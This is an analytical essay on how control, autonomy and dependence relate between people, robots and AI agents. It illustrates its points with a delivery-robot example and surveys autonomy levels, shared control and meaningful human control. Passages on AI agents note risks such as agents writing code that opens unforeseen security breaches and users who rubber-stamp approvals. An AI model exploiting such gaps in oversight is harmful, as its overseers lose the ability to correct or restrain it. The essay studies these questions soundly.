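# Control and Autonomy Between People, Machines and Artificial Agents

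## What control, autonomy and dependence mean

Control, autonomy and dependence are relations between two parties, which may be people, machines or computer programs. Several fields study them. Cybernetics, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s, deals with how a system steers itself or another system towards a goal. Roboticists ask how much a machine can do without a person's help or orders. Researchers in human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers) ask how much control people keep as machines do more.

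"Autonomy" can mean freedom from orders or freedom from needing help. Unless such terms are defined, it is hard to check two plausible claims about control. People often assume that the more one party controls another, the less autonomy the controlled party has. Some add that the controller comes to depend on whatever it controls.

Suppose a dispatcher sends a delivery robot to one of four destinations and can halt it at any moment. The robot picks one of eight routes. On the way it has to pass a locked gate, and only the dispatcher has the code. The dispatcher also has a second robot that could do the same job. This is delegation, because the dispatcher relies on the robot to carry out part of a plan and leaves it some choice about how.

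### Control

A controls an aspect of B's behaviour or state when A can steer that aspect towards a value A has chosen. The dispatcher controls the robot's destination and whether the robot moves at all.

In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, Dennett (2019) distinguishes causation from control, using remote control and ballistic trajectories as examples. A gunner causes the whole flight of a shell and has some control, by aiming, over where it lands, but can't correct for a gust of wind after firing. The pilot of a remote-controlled aircraft can still correct its course during the flight.

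Some definitions do not separate control from influence. *Control*, an entry in the online cybernetics reference Principia Cybernetica Web, gives two definitions. Arbib defines control narrowly, as choosing the inputs to a system so that its state or outputs change in, or close to, some desired way. Krippendorff's definition includes any constraining effect on a variable and any one-way communication that conditions what the receiver does. By Krippendorff's definition, whoever puts up a "wet floor" sign controls everyone who reads it. This is influence rather than control, because the sign may slow most readers but gives nobody the means to bring a particular walker to a particular speed.

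*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control much more fully, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it comes whatever anyone does, and someone who buys a lottery ticket doesn't control whether they win, because luck is not reliable. A dispatcher who orders a robot with a dead battery to stay where it is also controls nothing by giving the order, because the robot would stay there anyway.

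Chin and his co-authors avoid talk of control *over* something because they care about whether people get what they want, and a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook still goes hungry. That approach suits their subject, but it works less well for asking what A's control does to B, which requires a definition that includes B. Their tests still apply, though: control must be reliable, and the outcome must not be a foregone conclusion.

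To have control, A must keep sensing, deciding and intervening, because the surroundings keep changing. Chin and colleagues describe this as a loop. The dispatcher therefore needs reports of where the robot is and a link for sending commands. A dispatcher with only the link could order the robot to the harbour but would never learn that it was stuck behind a lorry, and one with only the reports could watch the robot but not direct it. A also needs a wide enough range of ways to intervene. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby stated this in 1956 as the law of requisite variety, which holds that a system must have the capacity to counter the disturbances it meets. For example, a dispatcher who can only halt the robot can stop it from reaching the wrong address but can't send it to the right one.

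Whether A also needs a model of B is more contentious. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) observe in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the proof is narrower than the title, covering only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. Researchers in artificial life have also built many agents that do their tasks without any apparent model.

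Virgo and his co-authors prove a replacement. They take an agent with possible states X and an environment with possible states Y, which change each other step by step. An observer marks off a "good set" G of joint states, such as those in which the room is between 19 and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if G contains a non-empty set R that is closed under the dynamics, meaning that once the joint state is in R, it stays there. A system that starts outside R has no such guarantee. Whenever this condition holds, an observer can interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment, which the agent updates consistently as it receives new sensor input. So every good regulator has a model, in a sense, but the observer attributes this model to the agent, and it may be trivial. Having a model is therefore an easy requirement to meet, and the interesting question in practice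 is how good the controller's model is.

The same definition treats agent and environment almost symmetrically, so nothing in the dynamics identifies one of them as the controller. The observer decides which one to regard as having a goal. This causes no confusion with a dispatcher and a robot, because everyone knows who chose the destination. But when two programs constantly adjust to each other, there may be no fact about which controls the other until someone specifies whose goal counts.

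### Autonomy

Autonomy is an agent's self-government in some respect and relative to some other party. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes two senses. Self-sufficiency is the ability to reach one's goals without outside help, and the paper's example is the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control in choosing goals or means. The Mars Rover had little self-directedness because NASA's engineers controlled it tightly.

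An agent can have self-sufficiency without self-directedness, and vice versa. Johnson and his co-authors illustrate the first case with a scale of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978 for underwater robots. Level 1 leaves everything to the human, and at level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the human. In a slightly altered version of level 6, the computer works out the options, selects one, gives the human plenty of time to stop it, carries out the action and reports on it if asked. The machine can do every part of the task itself, so it is fully autonomous in the sense of self-sufficiency, even though its place on the scale suggests semi-autonomy. Johnson and his co-authors judge that it has no autonomy in the sense of self-directedness, because all its work is subject to the human's direction and initiative. That is perhaps too strong, since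 the machine has some latitude about means when it selects an action, even if the human can veto it, but its autonomy still differs greatly between the two senses.

The cars in the DARPA Urban Challenge, an American race for driverless vehicles, illustrate the other half. They had to find their way over a course with no human directing them, and some could follow the road but could not deal with traffic. The delivery robot at the gate is in a similar position, because it is free to choose among eight routes but cannot finish any of them without the code.

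*Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (Castelfranchi, 1995) distinguishes two kinds of self-directedness. Executive autonomy is roughly the freedom to choose how to pursue a goal, and motivational autonomy is roughly the freedom to choose which goals to have. The delivery robot has some executive autonomy but no motivational autonomy.

### Dependence

A depends on B for a goal when A cannot reach that goal without something B does or holds. Computer scientists have formal versions of this definition, but the plain one is enough here. The robot depends on the dispatcher to get past the gate. The dispatcher does not depend on that particular robot to get a parcel delivered, because the other robot can deliver it.

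In *Founding Autonomy*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004) treat dependence as the opposite of autonomy: for a given goal and resource, an agent is either autonomous from others or dependent on them. This is right for self-sufficiency but does not carry over to self-directedness, because the robot's need for a code does not by itself give the dispatcher any say over the route. It might give the dispatcher leverage over the route, which the dispatcher may or may not use. Castelfranchi and Falcone also argue that acting within a group can limit an agent's autonomy but can also increase it by giving the agent new powers and resources. The gate code is such a resource, since it lets the robot reach places it could not reach alone.

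In this sense, to depend on something is to need it. Johnson and his co-authors call such needs hard constraints and distinguish them from "soft interdependence", which covers warnings, progress reports and other help that a partner could manage without. For example, a message about heavy traffic may save the robot ten minutes, but if the robot would have arrived anyway, it did not depend on the message.

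### Three blanks to fill

"Control", "autonomy" and "dependence" mean little until we specify who they describe, relative to whom, and in what respect. Johnson et al. remark that virtually any machine is fully autonomous if its task is small enough. For example, a car that fails in traffic is fully autonomous at following an empty road. Control also depends on what we specify. Chin et al. describe a delivery company that sets its truck drivers' routes, while each driver sets and achieves goals about driving the truck and handing over the parcels. The company and the driver are both in control, at different levels, and losing control at the lower level doesn't necessarily mean losing it at the higher one.

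For the dispatcher and the robot, the blanks fill as follows.

| Relation | Who | Relative to whom | In what respect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Dispatcher | Robot | Which of four destinations; whether it moves |
| Self-directedness | Robot | Dispatcher | Which of eight routes |
| Lack of self-sufficiency (dependence) | Robot | Dispatcher | Passing the gate |
| No dependence | Dispatcher | First robot | Getting a parcel delivered |

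Whether the robot is autonomous, full stop, is a question without an answer.

### Confusion in the research

Researchers often don't say what they mean by autonomy or agency (roughly, the capacity to act and bring things about). *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 161 papers from 1990 to 2022 that discuss human autonomy or agency in human-computer interaction. Only 58 explicitly define either term. Another 47 imply a meaning through usage, and in 55 the meaning is unclear or inconsistent. One of the explicit definitions explains autonomy as "a sense of freedom and autonomy". Many authors use the two terms interchangeably. One paper on a two-player game first ties agency to making decisions rather than executing them, but later reports that the players who gave the orders wanted more agency in the shooting.

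Some of the confusions match the distinctions above. Bennett and colleagues found 50 papers that stress independence from others, often using "autonomy" as little more than a synonym for it, which conflates self-directedness with self-sufficiency. They found 54 that stress interdependence, meaning the ways other people make a person's autonomy possible. Papers also differ in whether they address having control or feeling it. They counted 80 papers that deal only with what people can materially do, 46 that deal only with their experience (including the sense of agency, the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world), and 33 that cover both.

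The counts come from only six publication venues, and one author did nearly all the coding, with a second checking 13 papers. The review also excludes the autonomy of machines, so it would be rash to apply its percentages to robotics. Still, because only about a third of the papers define their central term, this literature is poorly suited to settling whether control reduces autonomy.

Three of the papers report "paradoxes", in which restricting people's autonomy or agency also seemed to increase it. Some users blocked their own access to digital distractions to reach longer-term goals. People with mild cognitive impairment accepted a veto on risky websites because this let them keep browsing independently. Bennett and colleagues note that the restriction and the gain were on different time-scales in every case: the restriction applied to an episode of use, and the gain to life more broadly.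 Once these time-scales are specified, the findings no longer seem paradoxical, since less freedom in one respect can lead to more in another.

### Four relations and a separate question

On the binary view of how A's control over B relates to B's autonomy relative to A, B is either autonomous or controlled, with nothing in between. The dispatcher picks the robot's destination, so on this view the robot is controlled, and its eight possible routes give it no autonomy.

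A trade-off is a matter of degree, in which more control by one party means less autonomy for the other. The robot can still choose among four routes if the dispatcher rules out half of them, but it has no choice if the dispatcher names the route. Some definitions of autonomy make the trade-off true by definition. According to *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction*, the predominant definition in that field is the degree to which a robot operates without continuous supervision or intervention by a human operator, so high autonomy means low operator involvement. This definition also treats involvement as if it were control. A dispatcher who watches the robot all day without touching the halt button is very involved, even though the robot chooses every turn.

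Control and autonomy are compatible when both can be high at once. For example, a dispatcher can have full say over a robot's destination while the robot has full say over the route. A sceptic could fairly object that this only divides up the decisions, and that within any single decision, more control for the dispatcher still means less autonomy for the robot. The example alone does not answer that objection.

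Calling control and autonomy complementary is a stronger claim. It means that more of one raises the amount or usefulness of the other. Suppose a dispatcher sends a robot to the harbour, but roadworks close a street on the way. If the robot has only one fixed route, along that street, it cannot get there. If it has eight routes, it can probably find a way round. The choice of routes provides the variety that Ashby's law requires, which makes the dispatcher's control over the destination more reliable. So even if there is a trade-off between the two parties over the route, the robot's freedom to choose the route can add to the dispatcher's control over the destination.

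Reverse dependence, the controller's dependence on the party it controls, is a separate question. Principia Cybernetica Web describes control as asymmetric, in that the controller may change the other system in any way, even destroy it, while that system can affect the controller only by changing the controller's picture of it. This asymmetry doesn't settle whether the controller needs the system it controls. With a second robot in reserve, the dispatcher can lose the first and still deliver. If the dispatcher sells the second robot, every parcel depends on the first, even though the halt button still works, the dispatcher still picks among four destinations and the robot still picks among eight routes.

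## Views on which control excludes autonomy

Under the binary view, the delivery robot has no autonomy, which seems a hasty conclusion given that it can choose among eight routes. The best defence of the view is that autonomy depends on where an agent's goals come from, not on whether it can choose its route.

### Autonomy as making one's own goals

*A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) sorts everything in the world into three nested classes. An object is a set of attributes and a set of actions it can perform. An agent is an object with at least one goal, which is a state of affairs to bring about. An autonomous agent is an agent with at least one motivation, which is a desire or preference that can lead it to generate goals. Greed, for example, is a motivation rather than a goal because it doesn't describe a particular state of the world, but it might produce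 the goal of robbing a bank.

On this view, very little is needed to be an agent. A coffee cup is an agent while someone uses it to hold coffee, and is otherwise just an object. It can't be autonomous, because its goal belongs to whoever filled it. A factory robot can be autonomous, because it can generate its own goals. In one example, a robot has three motivations: achievement (fitting tyres to cars), hunger (keeping its power up) and self-preservation. Its goals are normally about tyres, but it generates the goal of recharging when its battery runs low and the goal of pausing when it is close to overheating.

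The argument that autonomy is all or nothing is a regress argument. A cup gets its goal from a person, and a program may get its goal from a second program, which got it from a third. The chain has to start with an agent that generated the goal rather than adopting it. For any particular goal, then, an agent either started the chain or didn't.

An advantage of this definition is that an agent can need help without being less autonomous. A tyre robot that needs a person to plug in its charger has still generated the goal of recharging. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, in *Autonomy*, contrast this definition with the more common practice of treating autonomy as independence, which comes in degrees. They accept independence as a useful approximation, since engineers can measure and adjust it (by an agent's share in decision-making, for instance, as Barber and Martin do), but they don't think it is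 the same as autonomy.

In the short position paper *Autonomy*, Luck and d'Inverno conclude that controlling autonomy from outside is "by definition impossible". If the dispatcher sets the robot's goal, the robot has adopted that goal and not generated it. A designer can, however, choose the agent's motivations in advance, which builds the control into the agent. Luck and d'Inverno also say that many problems don't need autonomy, and that it could be very dangerous in a tank or a missile.

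I think the argument establishes something, but less than the binary view needs.

A dispatcher can't both give a robot a goal and have the robot come up with that same goal unprompted. But a designer who chooses an agent's motivations also steers its later goals towards ones the designer wants. This is still control, though it is weaker than a pilot's because the designer, like a gunner, does all the steering in advance.

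Outsiders can also control an agent through its circumstances. Suppose a foreman wants the tyre robot off the line at noon every day, so he fits it with a battery that runs low at noon. He gives no orders and doesn't change its motivations. The robot still generates its own goal of recharging, but the foreman controls it by deciding when that happens.

Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe set aside the possibility of degrees of goal generation in a parenthesis, but it deserves more attention. One robot might generate all its goals and another only one in ten, yet the formal definition puts both in the same class because it requires only that the set of motivations not be empty. A yes-or-no question about whether goals are self-generated makes much less sense for a whole agent than for a single goal.

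### Autonomy as nobody holding authority

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, instead defines autonomy as the absence of a mandate, which is a record of what an agent may do on someone's behalf. That person (the principal) creates the mandate by authorising the agent and can revoke it. An agent is autonomous at time t if no mandate is in force, written J_t = ∅, and delegated otherwise.

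On this definition, an agent can be autonomous even if someone else gave it all its goals, as long as that person keeps no authority over how it pursues them. An autonomous agent still has an owner, who keeps it running and can shut it down. A "self-driving" car is delegated rather than autonomous, because its owner sets the destination and can override the trip.

The two binary definitions therefore classify some agents differently, which counts against the view that there is one obvious line between autonomous and controlled agents. The tyre robot is autonomous under Luck and d'Inverno's definition, but under Ferreira's it is delegated if the factory authorised it to fit tyres and can withdraw that authority. An agent with no motivations, whose maker gave it a fixed set of goals and then gave up all authority over it, is autonomous under Ferreira's definition but not under Luck and d'Inverno's.

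The best reason for wanting a yes-or-no answer here is to assign responsibility. Ferreira holds the principal answerable for the agent's behaviour while a mandate is in force, and the owner responsible when there is no mandate. On this view, if a delivery robot knocks down a cyclist, who is responsible depends on whether anybody had authorised the robot to be there.

Authority is different from control. A dispatcher whose radio link has failed still holds the mandate but can't steer anything. An autonomous agent's owner can control whether it runs by switching it off, even without holding a mandate. Ferreira wants every agent to have an identifiable owner with a working off-switch, so even autonomous agents would be under control in this respect.

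Ferreira's definition classifies agents by who answers for them, regardless of how much they decide. Suppose the delivery firm dissolves at midnight and nobody inherits its authority over the robot, which carries on through its list of parcels. By this definition the robot becomes autonomous at midnight, although it has the same eight routes, the same locked gate and the same choices as before. Under the definition, an assistant with the mandate "take care of my travel", which decides for itself when to act and what to book, and a program that performs one small task on request are both delegated.

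### Control by degrees

The trade-off view treats control and autonomy as matters of degree. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate underwater vehicles from a distance, and their ten-level scale became the standard way of describing how people and computers divide the work. PetroWiki, an online encyclopedia of petroleum engineering, credits them with being among the first to publish the idea that automation isn't all or nothing. The scale runs from full human control at level 1 to a computer that ignores the person at level 10, with intermediate steps such as level 2, where the person asks the computer to suggest options. A single scale like this implies that the person loses whatever the machine gains, an assumption later critics reject.

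Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, ask which functions of a system to automate and to what extent. They distinguish four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A delivery robot could collect and analyse all the traffic data while the dispatcher makes every decision. Calling that robot "half automated" would not show that the dispatcher still makes the decisions, the part that matters most for control.

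They also observe that automation changes what people do and doesn't simply replace it. A dispatcher who stops driving a robot by hand has to start watching it, which is a different job. So even here, the machine doesn't necessarily take on exactly what the person gives up. Jamieson and Skraaning go further, agreeing with a fellow researcher that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The levels give designers a convenient vocabulary, but they are weak evidence that a trade-off exists.

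### Blending two inputs

In some machines the trade-off is a line of arithmetic. Owan, Garbini and Devasia (2015), in *Uncertainty-based Arbitration of Human-Machine Shared Control*, had a person and a computer jointly steer a robot arm that had to put a peg into a hole. The computer followed a path it had planned to where the hole ought to be. The person could see through a camera where the hole really was, and steered with a hand-held device. The arm received a blend of the two:

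q_ref = αq_m + (1 − α)q_h

Here q_m is the machine's target position, q_h is the person's target position, q_ref is the position sent to the arm, and α is a number between 0 and 1 called the level of autonomy. If α is 0.8 and the person moves their hand by 5 cm, the arm moves by 1 cm. The weights always add to 1, so increasing the machine's weight reduces the person's by the same amount.

Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe remark that the hard part of adjustable autonomy is knowing when to adjust it. Owan and colleagues address this by setting the machine's share of control, α, to 1 − P(E), where P(E) is the probability that the machine fails. They treat the true position of the surface as normally distributed around the expected one, and the chance of failure as the chance that the machine has already reached the surface. One standard deviation short of the expected position, α is about 0.84. At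 the expected position it is 0.5, and beyond that it falls towards 0, so the person gets more control where the machine's map is least reliable. With this scheme, the person and machine together could finish the task with errors in the hole's position more than five times as large as the machine could tolerate alone.

α is the weight given to the machine's input, which isn't quite the same as the machine's share of control. The machine's path in this experiment was fixed in advance and didn't respond to the person. As long as α is below 1, a person who can see the arm and reach far enough can make up for a small weight with a large movement. Suppose α is 0.8, the machine's path is at position 0, and the person wants the arm at 1 cm. They move their hand to 5 cm and the arm goes to 1 cm. The device pushes back with a spring force that grows with α, here about 3 newtons, or roughly the weight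 of 300 grams. This force is a nuisance, but the person can still put the arm where they want it. The formula guarantees a trade-off in weights, but whether there is also a trade-off in control depends on how far the person can reach and whether the machine counters their movements.

### Levels for AI agents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) applies the same idea to AI agents, which are programs built on AI models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. It defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without user involvement, and it distinguishes five levels by the role left to the user, who may be a person or another agent. Its running example is a request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and the agent uses the same model and tools at every level.

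| Level | User's role | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plan and run the whole job; the agent acts only on request or with approval |
| 2 | Collaborator | Edit the plan, divide the work, take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Comment, pause the agent and ask for changes, perhaps without being able to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Approve or reject certain actions, supply passwords, clear obstacles |
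| 5 | Observer | Read the logs and use an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a program that can only use a calculator has high autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background all day.

Like the usual definition in human-robot interaction, this one makes control and autonomy trade off, but only if involvement counts as control. A level 4 user who approves every request without reading it is involved but controls very little. Feng and colleagues worry about this kind of rubber-stamping. They also judge that a level 5 agent that earns money entirely on its own poses similar risks to a level 4 agent that needs one simple approval to do so.

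The proposed test for an agent's autonomy level has a related problem. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, then adds user involvement until the agent passes. The least involvement that suffices determines the level. But an agent built to run alone may be bad at its task. It will then need more help and may get a lower level, even though its user has gained no control. The test would then measure self-sufficiency, while the five roles are mostly about self-directedness.

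In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) turn the trade-off between control and autonomy into an argument about risk. They also use five levels and list who is in control at each. When a program only displays a model's output, the human is in control. When the model can call tools, the human determines what functions the program performs and the system determines how. In a multi-step agent, the human determines which functions exist, and the system determines which to use, when and how. At the highest level, the model writes and runs new code, and the system is in control.

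Mitchell and colleagues then go through fourteen values, from accuracy to truthfulness, and ask how more autonomy affects each. For some, such as assistiveness and efficiency, benefits and risks both rise. For safety, security and privacy, they find that the risk rises. In the case of security, developers control which code the agent can reach at the first four levels, so they can block actions such as communication with third parties. An agent that writes its own code can open breaches they didn't foresee. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that developers should stick to semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control. They also recall a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by checking one warning system against another.

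The point about code is strong. The general claim that risk grows as a user cedes control is less well supported, since it rests on a reading of research and product descriptions rather than on measurements, and several of the fourteen values give reasons both for and against ceding control. Risk can also grow without any loss of control, as when a user swaps a hand saw for a chainsaw. Even at the top level, the sample code in the paper's table starts from a user's request, so somebody still chooses the task but can no longer be sure that certain things can't happen during the work.

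### When the trade-off must hold

Information theory shows when one party's gain has to be the other's loss. Let A be the dispatcher's choice, B the robot's choice, and S the outcome, here the robot's destination and route. The entropy H(S) is the uncertainty about the outcome, measured in bits. With n equally likely outcomes it is log₂ n, so four outcomes give 2 bits. The mutual information I(A;S) = H(S) − H(S|A) is how much learning A reduces that uncertainty, where H(S|A) is the average uncertainty about S that remains once A is known. I(B;S) is the same measure for the robot's choice.

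If A and B are independent, so that knowing one tells us nothing about the other, then

I(A;S) + I(B;S) ≤ H(S)

To see why, imagine learning A first and B second. The total we learn about S is

I(A,B;S) = I(A;S) + I(B;S|A)

where I(B;S|A) is what B adds once we know A. Mutual information is symmetric, so this term also equals H(B|A) − H(B|A,S), which is what S tells us about B once we know A. Independence makes H(B|A) equal to H(B). And H(B|A,S) is at most H(B|S), because extra knowledge never increases uncertainty on average. So I(B;S|A) is at least H(B) − H(B|S), which is I(B;S). It follows that I(A;S) + I(B;S) is at most I(A,B;S). Finally, the two choices together can't remove more uncertainty than there was, so I(A,B;S) is at most H(S).

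The robot's and the dispatcher's choices need to be independent. If the robot copied the dispatcher's choice, the sum would count the same bits twice and could be twice H(S).

In the example of the dispatcher with four destinations and the robot with eight routes to each, there are 32 equally likely outcomes, so H(S) is 5 bits. The dispatcher has 2 of these bits and the robot has the other 3. If the dispatcher also picks the route, the dispatcher has all 5 and the robot has 0. The trade-off view describes this situation, in which the set of outcomes is fixed and the two parties together fully determine which one occurs, so any bit that one gains the other must lose.

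But the set of outcomes need not be fixed. If the robot gets a better map, with 32 routes to each destination instead of eight, there are 128 outcomes and H(S) is 7 bits. The dispatcher still has 2 bits and the robot now has 5, so the robot has gained autonomy without the dispatcher losing control. However, the dispatcher's share of the total has fallen from two fifths to two sevenths, which is roughly what bothers Mitchell and colleagues. If some of the new routes run through a school playground, the dispatcher's control over the destination, still 2 bits, won't keep the robot out of the playground.

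Slack can also exist when the outcomes stay the same. Suppose a steering fault makes the robot take one of the original eight routes at random. The dispatcher has 2 bits, the robot has none, and neither has the other 3. Repairing the fault gives those 3 bits to the robot without reducing the dispatcher's 2.

The exclusive-or is a stranger case, in which the outcome depends on whether two choices differ. For example, a staircase lamp with a switch at each end might be on when the switches are in different positions and off when they match. Two people each set one switch by tossing a fair coin, without seeing the other's. The state of the lamp has 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing one switch leaves the lamp as likely to be on as off, so each person alone has 0 bits. The two switches together determine the lamp's state, so the pair has 1 bit.

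Bits are only a proxy for control and autonomy. They measure how varied a choice is, not how much it matters. An off-switch that someone uses on one trip in a thousand carries about 0.01 bits, but it may be the most important control there is. A robot that picks its route by rolling a die gets the same 3 bits as one that considers the traffic. The measure also leaves out the robot's need for the dispatcher's code to get past the gate.

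These measures can miss control altogether. In the staircase example, if the second person sees the first switch before setting their own, they can have the lamp on or off as they please. But if they want it on half the time, at random, the position of their switch still carries 0 bits about the lamp, because that position depends as much on the first switch as on what they want. We find the missing bit only if we measure what the person wanted instead of how they set the switch.

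## How a system can be highly autonomous and still under control

A lift is hard to place on a single scale from human control to full automation, such as Sheridan and Verplank's. The passenger picks the floor, and the machine selects which car to send, opens the doors only at a landing and keeps the car from falling even if a cable breaks. The lift is highly automated, but the passenger still controls where it takes them.

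Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, blames the scale, which he admits he printed in his own textbook. He replaces it with a chart that has separate axes for automation and human control, so a design can be high on both. He gives example devices for each quadrant and shows four ways engineers could design the same hospital pain pump.

| Automation | Human control | Device | Pain pump |
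|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Mousetrap | A drip gives a fixed dose at regular times |
| High | Low | Airbag | Sensors and a program choose the dose |
| Low | High | Piano | The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose, and a timer blocks doses that come too close together |
| High | High | Digital camera | The patient squeezes a trigger, a program chooses a safe dose, and hospital staff monitor hundreds of pumps |

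Shneiderman recommends combining high automation with high human control for complex, poorly understood tasks. Other tasks can call for less of one or the other. An airbag has to inflate before anyone could decide to inflate it, and someone learning the piano wants to do the playing themselves.

He also marks a danger zone at the far end of each axis. His main example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software relied on a single sensor. The designers believed the software could not fail, so they left it out of the manual and nobody trained the pilots to override it. He also cites a fatal Tesla crash in 2016. To illustrate excessive human control, he points to the many interlocks that engineers have had to add to machines. One of them lets a pilot engage reverse thrust only once a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground.

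I don't think these cases fit the chart very well. If the two axes are separate, a lot of automation should not reduce human control. The 737 MAX crashes are better evidence of too little control than of too much automation, because the pilots lacked knowledge of the software and training in how to switch it off. An airliner with the same software, a full manual and trained pilots would be just as automated and much easier to control.

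Automation isn't quite the same as autonomy. A lift is self-sufficient because it can reach the fourth floor without help, but it has almost no choice about how to get there. An automatic camera is more self-directed because it chooses the focus and aperture for the picture the photographer wants to take. If it focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the photographer can correct it by tapping the person on the screen.

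### Control at different levels

In his paper, Shneiderman first lists anti-lock brakes with airbags as devices with high automation and low human control. He later includes them among his examples of how a design can have high levels of both automation and human control.

A system can be highly autonomous and still under control because the two descriptions apply to different things. When a driver brakes hard on ice, anti-lock brakes release and reapply faster than any person could manage. The driver doesn't control the pressure on each wheel from moment to moment. But because the wheels keep their grip, the driver can still steer, and so has more control over where the car goes than with ordinary brakes.

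This fits the example of a delivery company and its truck drivers, which Chin and colleagues use to argue that control is relative to who holds it and at what level. In their account, lower-level goals serve higher-level ones, and one party can control another indirectly by setting constraints and incentives.

Usually, one party sets the goal and some limits and keeps the power to stop the other, which chooses the means. Suppose the dispatcher sends the delivery robot to the harbour, forbids any route through a school playground and can press a halt button at any time. The robot can no longer choose its destination. If two of the eight routes cross a playground, the limit leaves six, and the robot's choice of route shrinks from 3 bits to about 2.6. The halt button doesn't restrict the robot until the dispatcher presses it. The dispatcher therefore gains a good deal of control with a fairly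 small loss of autonomy for the robot.

The objection that this only divides up the decisions is mostly right about any single decision, as with the playground rule, but the two levels are connected. The robot can use its freedom over the route to get round a closed street, but it can also defeat the dispatcher's goal by choosing badly. If it picks a road that floods at high tide, it never reaches the harbour. Chin and colleagues therefore require the lower-level goals to be sufficiently aligned with the higher-level ones.

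People have kept highly autonomous animals under control for thousands of years. In *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*, Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024) use a horse and rider as a model for people and intelligent machines. The horse and rider can negotiate direction, speed and complicated manoeuvres through the bit and reins. This also takes training and trust, and it doesn't work with every animal. People don't ride tigers, and zebras are much harder to tame than horses. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic required every driver to be able to control a vehicle or guide an animal. According to Flemisch and colleagues, the part about animals later provided a loophole for cars that nobody steers directly.

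The horse is harder to reconcile with the binary view than the robot is. It has its own motivations, such as hunger and fear, so it counts as autonomous by Luck and d'Inverno's definition, yet on most days the rider can still get it to the next village.

### Meaningful human control

When people control a machine from several levels above its actions, their control can become so weak that it exists in name only. This worry first arose over weapons that select their own targets. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36, and note that the phrase still has no agreed definition.

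A common proposal was to keep an operator somewhere in the chain of decisions that leads to a strike. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* argues that this is too loose because the operator sees only part of the situation, has little time and tends to accept whatever the machine proposes. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* adds that the machine may work at a pace and scale that no person can supervise. Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, points out that an operator may be able to affect some parts of a system but not those that matter most.

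Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give the most influential account of what would be enough for human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They start from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if it came from a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn this into two conditions for machines.

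The tracking condition is that the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, so if those reasons change, the behaviour should change too. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts this with control theory in engineering, which looks at the causal link between controller and machine. Tracking is a matter of degree and doesn't require anyone to operate the system directly. But someone must decide whose reasons count, as *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians, observes.

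Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can and can't do, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. That person needn't be in control when something goes wrong. The standard example is a drunk driver, who may be unable to steer by the time of the crash but chose to drink and then to get into the car.

A landmine can meet the tracing condition but fail the tracking condition. Suppose a trained army engineer lays one, knows exactly what sets it off and accepts responsibility for the result. We can trace the explosion to someone who understood it. But the mine goes off under a child just as it would under a soldier, so it does not track the reasons that matter.

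Conversely, a system can track the right reasons when there is nobody to trace its behaviour to. The delivery robot might learn from hours of video to pull over for ambulances, and do so whenever it should. But its maker might then go bankrupt, and the firm that buys the robot at auction might have no idea how it works or that anyone might blame the firm for an accident.

Tracing is close to Ferreira's concern with who answers for an agent, but it also requires someone to understand the machine, which holding a mandate does not. Battaglia explains why tracing has to end with a person. In her view, a machine's autonomy describes what it can do in operation. Personal autonomy includes giving reasons to other people and answering to them, which she thinks machines can't do however advanced they become. She thinks this supports the view that machines should never have authority over life and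 death.

I think the two conditions are good tests of responsibility but weaker tests of control. The drunk driver is to blame but still can't keep the car on the road. Tracking has a different problem, because a system might respond perfectly to the public's moral reasons while its user has no way to change what it does.

### Personal assistants

That second gap matters a lot for AI assistants that manage someone's diary, travel and contracts. In *Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?*, Kuilman, Nyholm and colleagues (2025) adapt to such assistants four properties that earlier researchers derived from tracking and tracing. The user must know what the assistant should and shouldn't do. The assistant's course of action must make sense to the user, who can ask about it. The user or somebody else must be able to watch the assistant's decisions and intervene. The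 user must also be told where a course of action is leading and what will follow from it.

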